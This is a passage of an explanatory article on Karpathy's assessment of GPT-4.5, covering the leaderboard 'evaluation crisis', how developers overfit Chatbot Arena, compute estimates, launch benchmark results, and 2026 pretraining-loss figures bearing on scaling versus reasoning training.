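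Tests of single answers also don't show what a model is like over a long conversation, which many users care about. Karpathy's voters saw one answer at a time, in an image, and could not reply to it. GPT-4.5's admirers often mentioned how it did in long conversations. One of them, Aaron Ng, had chatted with it for two days on many subjects and said that anyone who talked to it long enough would agree it was the best model anywhere.

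### The "evaluation crisis"

Soon after the vote, Karpathy wrote on X that there was "an evaluation crisis" and that he didn't know which measurements to look at. He said MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, had been useful for a few years, but that time was long past. He still liked SWE-Bench Verified, which asks models to fix real problems in software, but thought it too narrow. Chatbot Arena had received so much attention ("partly my fault?" he wrote) that developers had started to overfit to it, improving their models' Arena scores without making the models better in general.

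He listed three ways of doing this:

- **Collecting the questions.** When an Arena visitor types a question, the site sends it to the developer's servers to get an answer. The developer can gather these questions and train on similar ones.
- **Testing many private versions.** A developer can enter a series of unreleased models and keep the one that scores best.
- **Training on the rankings.** A developer can use the voters' preferences directly as a training signal, so that the model learns to write what Arena visitors like.

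Karpathy gave no evidence for these claims in the post, but *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, documented the private testing in April 2025. It reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the Arena before releasing Llama 4. Testing so many versions gives a developer an advantage even if all of them are equally good. If the random error in each rating is typically 10 points, the luckiest of 27 equally good versions will score about 20 points above its true level on average, which is as large as the lead that put Grok 3 in first place that February.

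Karpathy still thought the Arena was roughly acceptable, partly for lack of anything better. Mowshowitz called it "mostly useless now" and was surprised that developers had taken so long to game it.

Karpathy also doubted his own method. Without good comprehensive tests, he had turned to vibe checks, but he now feared they were misleading because the samples were too small and left too much room for confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever supports what one already believes. His blind vote had addressed part of the bias problem by hiding the models' names from everyone except him, but it had not addressed the small samples. He concluded, "I don't really know how good these models are right now." He thought the most promising alternative was to combine the results of several private evaluations, and he was still waiting for such results when he tried Gemini 3 in November.

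## What he concluded about scale and reasoning, and what measurements show

In his launch-day post on GPT-4.5, Karpathy mainly treated the release as a chance to find out how much improvement comes from simply pretraining a bigger model. He expected a small gain in almost everything except mathematics and code.

### The argument of the launch post

Karpathy started from OpenAI's version numbers. Each increase of 0.5, he wrote, stood for roughly ten times more pretraining compute. Glenn Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a talk by the model's developers, records the same convention: each whole number meant a hundredfold increase. As a formula:

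compute ratio ≈ 100^(difference in version number)

He then recalled that GPT-1 barely produced coherent text and that GPT-2 was a "confused toy". GPT-3 was far more capable, and GPT-3.5 was good enough to become a product, ChatGPT. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was harder to see. Karpathy remembered a hackathon where people looked for prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5 and found few "slam dunk" examples. GPT-4 chose its words a little more creatively and understood the nuances of a prompt a little better. He compared this to rising water that lifts all boats, with everything improved by about 20%.

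He reasoned that if one tenfold increase had felt like that, the next probably would too. With GPT-4.5, he felt he was back at the hackathon. "Everything is a little bit better and it's awesome," he wrote in the passage Willison quotes.

Karpathy expected GPT-4.5 to show progress in knowledge, analogies, creativity and humour. Mathematics and code were the exception, because they need reinforcement learning. He expected a reasoning model built on an older, smaller base to beat GPT-4.5 on those tasks.

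Not everyone remembers GPT-4 as the subtle improvement Karpathy describes. At its launch, OpenAI showed it turning a hand-drawn sketch into a working website, which tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, called unimaginable for GPT-3.5. But the commenter on Mowshowitz's review who dismissed the talk of taste said that GPT-4's clear wins tended to be tricky or obscure, so someone who wasn't looking for them could easily think it was similar to GPT-3.5. Karpathy's memory may therefore be accurate about ordinary conversation but understate what GPT-4 could newly do.

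### Was the increase really tenfold?

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the model's system card that it improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x". Read literally, that means getting more out of each operation, not using more operations. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* put the increase in compute at "possibly 10x", but inferred this from a general remark by OpenAI about orders of magnitude. Karpathy, who had left OpenAI a year earlier, stated the 10x figure without qualification. The naming convention makes the figure plausible.

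For GPT-4 itself, tmychow used reports of 280 billion active parameters (those the network uses for any one token) and 13 trillion tokens:

6 × 280 × 10⁹ × 13 × 10¹² ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs

tmychow settled on 2.5 × 10²⁵ after checking this against other reports, so a tenfold increase would put GPT-4.5 at about 2.5 × 10²⁶.

However, most people compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, not with the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Another commenter on Mowshowitz's review argued that GPT-4o was roughly "GPT-4.25". By the formula above, GPT-4o would then have used about 3.2 times as much compute as GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 only about 3.2 times as much as GPT-4o.

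That is probably close to the upper limit for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that most leading models, including the reasoning model o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. If o3 was built on GPT-4o, as stated in the video review of GPT-4.5, GPT-4o can't have used more than that. The increase from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 was therefore probably between threefold and tenfold, and people who expected a full tenfold improvement over the ChatGPT they already knew were expecting too much.

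Other things besides compute also changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. OpenAI credited GPT-4.5 to "architecture and optimization innovations" as well as to more compute and data. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Over two years that would be a factor of 36, more than the tenfold increase whose effect Karpathy was trying to measure. Much of that gain may have come from post-training, but comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4.5 still can't isolate the effect of size.

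tmychow found a cleaner comparison in Meta's Llama 3 family. Meta released eight text models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months, so its methods had little time to improve in between. tmychow estimated how benchmark scores rose with compute across the family and extended the trend to GPT-4.5, which landed on it or slightly above. One reader objected that post-training had become more effective over the years, so finished models' scores say little about the base models underneath. Even so, this is decent evidence that GPT-4.5 improved by about as much as its size would suggest. It felt disappointing partly because OpenAI had released so many intermediate models since GPT-4.

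### Does better style come from size?

OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.5's "EQ", or emotional intelligence. According to AI News, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued that this came from post-training, not from the number of parameters. He saw it as a change in behaviour, not in ability, and thought suitable post-training could make GPT-4o or even GPT-3.5 act in much the same way.

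OpenAI's description mostly supports him. In the system card, OpenAI says that new alignment techniques, which trained the model on data derived from smaller models, improved its "steerability, understanding of nuance, and natural conversation". It says that larger-scale pretraining improved the model's knowledge and "associative thinking" and made it invent fewer facts. Associative thinking could include analogies and some kinds of humour, so size may have contributed to the writing too.

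Post-training could also have hidden some of the benefit of size. Tal Delbari, a user quoted in Mowshowitz's review, called GPT-4.5 "undercooked" because OpenAI had spent much longer refining GPT-4o. Mowshowitz thought instead that OpenAI had optimized GPT-4o too heavily for practical use, and that the model had lost something as a result.

To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, a developer would have to give a small and a large base model the same post-training and let readers compare the results blind. Nobody outside OpenAI could do that with these models. Karpathy's impression that GPT-4.5 was funnier is therefore weak evidence about pretraining, even if it was right.

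### What the launch results showed

OpenAI published these scores on the day of the launch:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
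| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

Test results supported Karpathy's prediction about knowledge. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, GPT-4.5 scored 78%, compared with 28% for GPT-4o. Newer training data can't explain the gain over GPT-4o, because both models' data ended in October 2023, as Willison noted. GPT-4.5 also beat o1, a much stronger reasoner, on SimpleQA, where o1 scored 47%.

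GPT-4.5 also gave fewer false answers than GPT-4o on SimpleQA (37.1% against 61.8%), mainly because it could answer more of the questions correctly. It was hardly any more likely to decline a question it couldn't answer. Its correct and false answers add up to 99.6%, so it declined almost no questions. The same sum for o1 is 91%, which suggests that o1 declined about one question in eleven.

In mathematics, GPT-4.5 scored almost four times as high as GPT-4o, the largest relative gain in the table, but the small reasoning model o3-mini scored more than twice as high as GPT-4.5. Karpathy was therefore right that a bigger model would not advance the state of the art where reasoning matters, although it did improve at mathematics.

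The coding results are more mixed. GPT-4.5 was far behind o3-mini on SWE-Bench Verified but three times as successful on SWE-Lancer. On another coding test, run by Paul Gauthier, it scored 45%, about twice GPT-4o's 23.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 60% on that test with its thinking mode switched off, and DeepSeek-V3, trained on a small budget, got 48%, so GPT-4.5 lacked more than long reasoning before answering. It trailed reasoning models most on OpenAI's test of whether models could reproduce code changes made by the company's own engineers. The video review gives the results as 6% for GPT-4o, 7% for GPT-4.5 and 42% for Deep Research, OpenAI's research tool built on o3.

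METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, placed GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1. It estimated a "time horizon" of about 30 minutes, meaning the model could complete half of tasks that long. METR had only seven days with an earlier version and used software tuned for o1, so the estimate is rough and may be a little low.

In the table, GPT-4.5's relative gains over GPT-4o range from 4% on multilingual knowledge to nearly 300% on the AIME. Karpathy's "20%" was a figure of speech, but such uneven gains don't fit well with the image of water lifting every boat equally. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about using AI, complained that OpenAI had relied on the usual coding and exam benchmarks. He thought it should also have measured critical thinking and idea generation, where he considered GPT-4.5 strong.

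### Four readings of Grok 3 and GPT-4.5

Gary Marcus took Grok 3 as evidence that scaling up pretraining had failed. xAI had advertised ten times the compute of earlier leading models, yet Grok 3 still made familiar mistakes and was only about level with its rivals. Mollick concluded nearly the opposite, that scaling still worked, because a young company had reached the frontier by using a great deal of compute.

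Mollick and Marcus can both cite Grok 3 because it doesn't show how much xAI would have achieved with less compute. Mowshowitz thought the company had got less from its compute than one would hope. A commenter on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* said many people believed Grok 3 used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If that is right, Mollick's conclusion holds in a limited sense, because compute can substitute for know-how. Marcus's case would need a comparison between models of different sizes trained by similar methods, and the Llama 3 comparison is evidence against it. His claim is better supported if it is only that bigger pretrained models had not produced AGI.

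Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, thought pretraining still worked but was a poor use of money in 2025. Its returns are "log-linear", which means that every tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of ability:

ability ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute)

The first tenfold increase might cost $18 million and the next $180 million, for the same improvement. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was still at the stage where such increases cost little. Epoch AI illustrated this with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling the pretraining compute, and at those prices it costs another $4 million instead of another $400 million. Epoch AI estimated that the new techniques could match the original model's performance with $20 million of pretraining.

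That advantage shrinks as spending on reinforcement learning grows. McGrew meant this when he said pretraining was "waiting for reasoning to catch up". His explanation fits the launch results best, since o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 on most reasoning tests at a small fraction of the price.

Mowshowitz objected that the two methods improve largely different abilities. He valued GPT-4.5 for its verbal intelligence, detailed knowledge and abstract writing skill, and recommended a reasoning model for code. The SimpleQA results support him on knowledge. The evidence on writing is mostly the disputed impressions behind the blind vote. Mowshowitz also did not think OpenAI had planned this outcome, and had "no doubt" that the company had hoped for much larger gains in every area.

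### What became of GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 was slow and expensive. Willison's summary of an online discussion with 324 comments took it 154 seconds and cost $2.11. The same amount of text would have cost about 8 cents at GPT-4o's prices. About six weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its service for developers. It stayed available in ChatGPT until 26 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Legacy model access for Enterprise and Edu users*.

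GPT-4.5's successor, GPT-5, came out in August 2025 and probably used less training compute. Epoch AI argued that OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model because it was under pressure from competitors and lacked the time to do the same with one as large as GPT-4.5. OpenAI continued to pretrain its models, although Fortune (2025) had called GPT-4.5 the last one built by the pretraining method behind ChatGPT. But it stopped releasing flagship models without training them to reason.

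### Karpathy's later view of reinforcement learning

In his review of 2025, published that December, Karpathy named reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the method behind reasoning models, as the new major stage of training. He wrote that it gave so much improvement for the money that developers gave it compute they had meant for pretraining. Models stayed about the same size, but developers trained them with reinforcement learning for much longer. This matches Epoch AI's account of GPT-5. It also extends Karpathy's argument from February, when he said only that mathematics and code needed this kind of training.

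Karpathy did not think reinforcement learning was a good method in principle, though he thought earlier methods were even worse. His October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has a chapter headed "RL is terrible". He objected that a model may take several wrong turns before reaching the right answer, and the training then reinforces those wrong turns along with the useful steps.

In April 2026, Karpathy argued that models were improving faster at code than at writing because this training needs answers that a program can check. This helps explain why GPT-4.5 kept its admirers after reasoning models had overtaken it in other areas, because the new training stage did much less to improve the qualities those admirers liked.

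### Loss figures from 2026

In 2025, outsiders had to judge pretraining through finished models. That changed when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's pretraining losses, which measure how badly a base model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. For a text of N tokens, the loss, or log-perplexity, is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(each token, given the ones before it)

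A lower loss is better. If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, 0.91 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 40%. OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code, which it had kept out of the training data.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.876 for GPT-4.5. The drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was less than half the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, though each supposedly took ten times more compute. Loss normally falls by less with each step, because some of any text is impossible to predict.

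Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer there, and so now a colleague of Karpathy's. The Japanese news site oaoage lists the losses beside scores on AECI, an index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
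| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

These figures are the best available test of what Karpathy wrote in February 2025. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o, with a clearly better base model. o1 gained 15.5 points with no visible improvement in its base, and o3 gained 22. Bigger pretraining helped, but reasoning training helped more, even on top of an older model. However, a general index doesn't measure whether GPT-4.5 was funnier.

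The losses are also evidence against the idea that GPT-4o was halfway to GPT-4.5, at least in predicting code. GPT-4o's loss was only about 0.006 below GPT-4's, and GPT-4.5's was another 0.028 lower. Even allowing for rounding, GPT-4o accounted for at most roughly a quarter of the total drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

Pretraining progress has since sped up, so people who concluded from GPT-4.5 that pretraining had reached its limit were wrong. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) took the data as confirmation of his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

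More compute may not be the main reason for the recovery. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than compute to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used less than 10²⁶ operations. That is less than half of tmychow's implied figure for GPT-4.5, which they far surpass. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.
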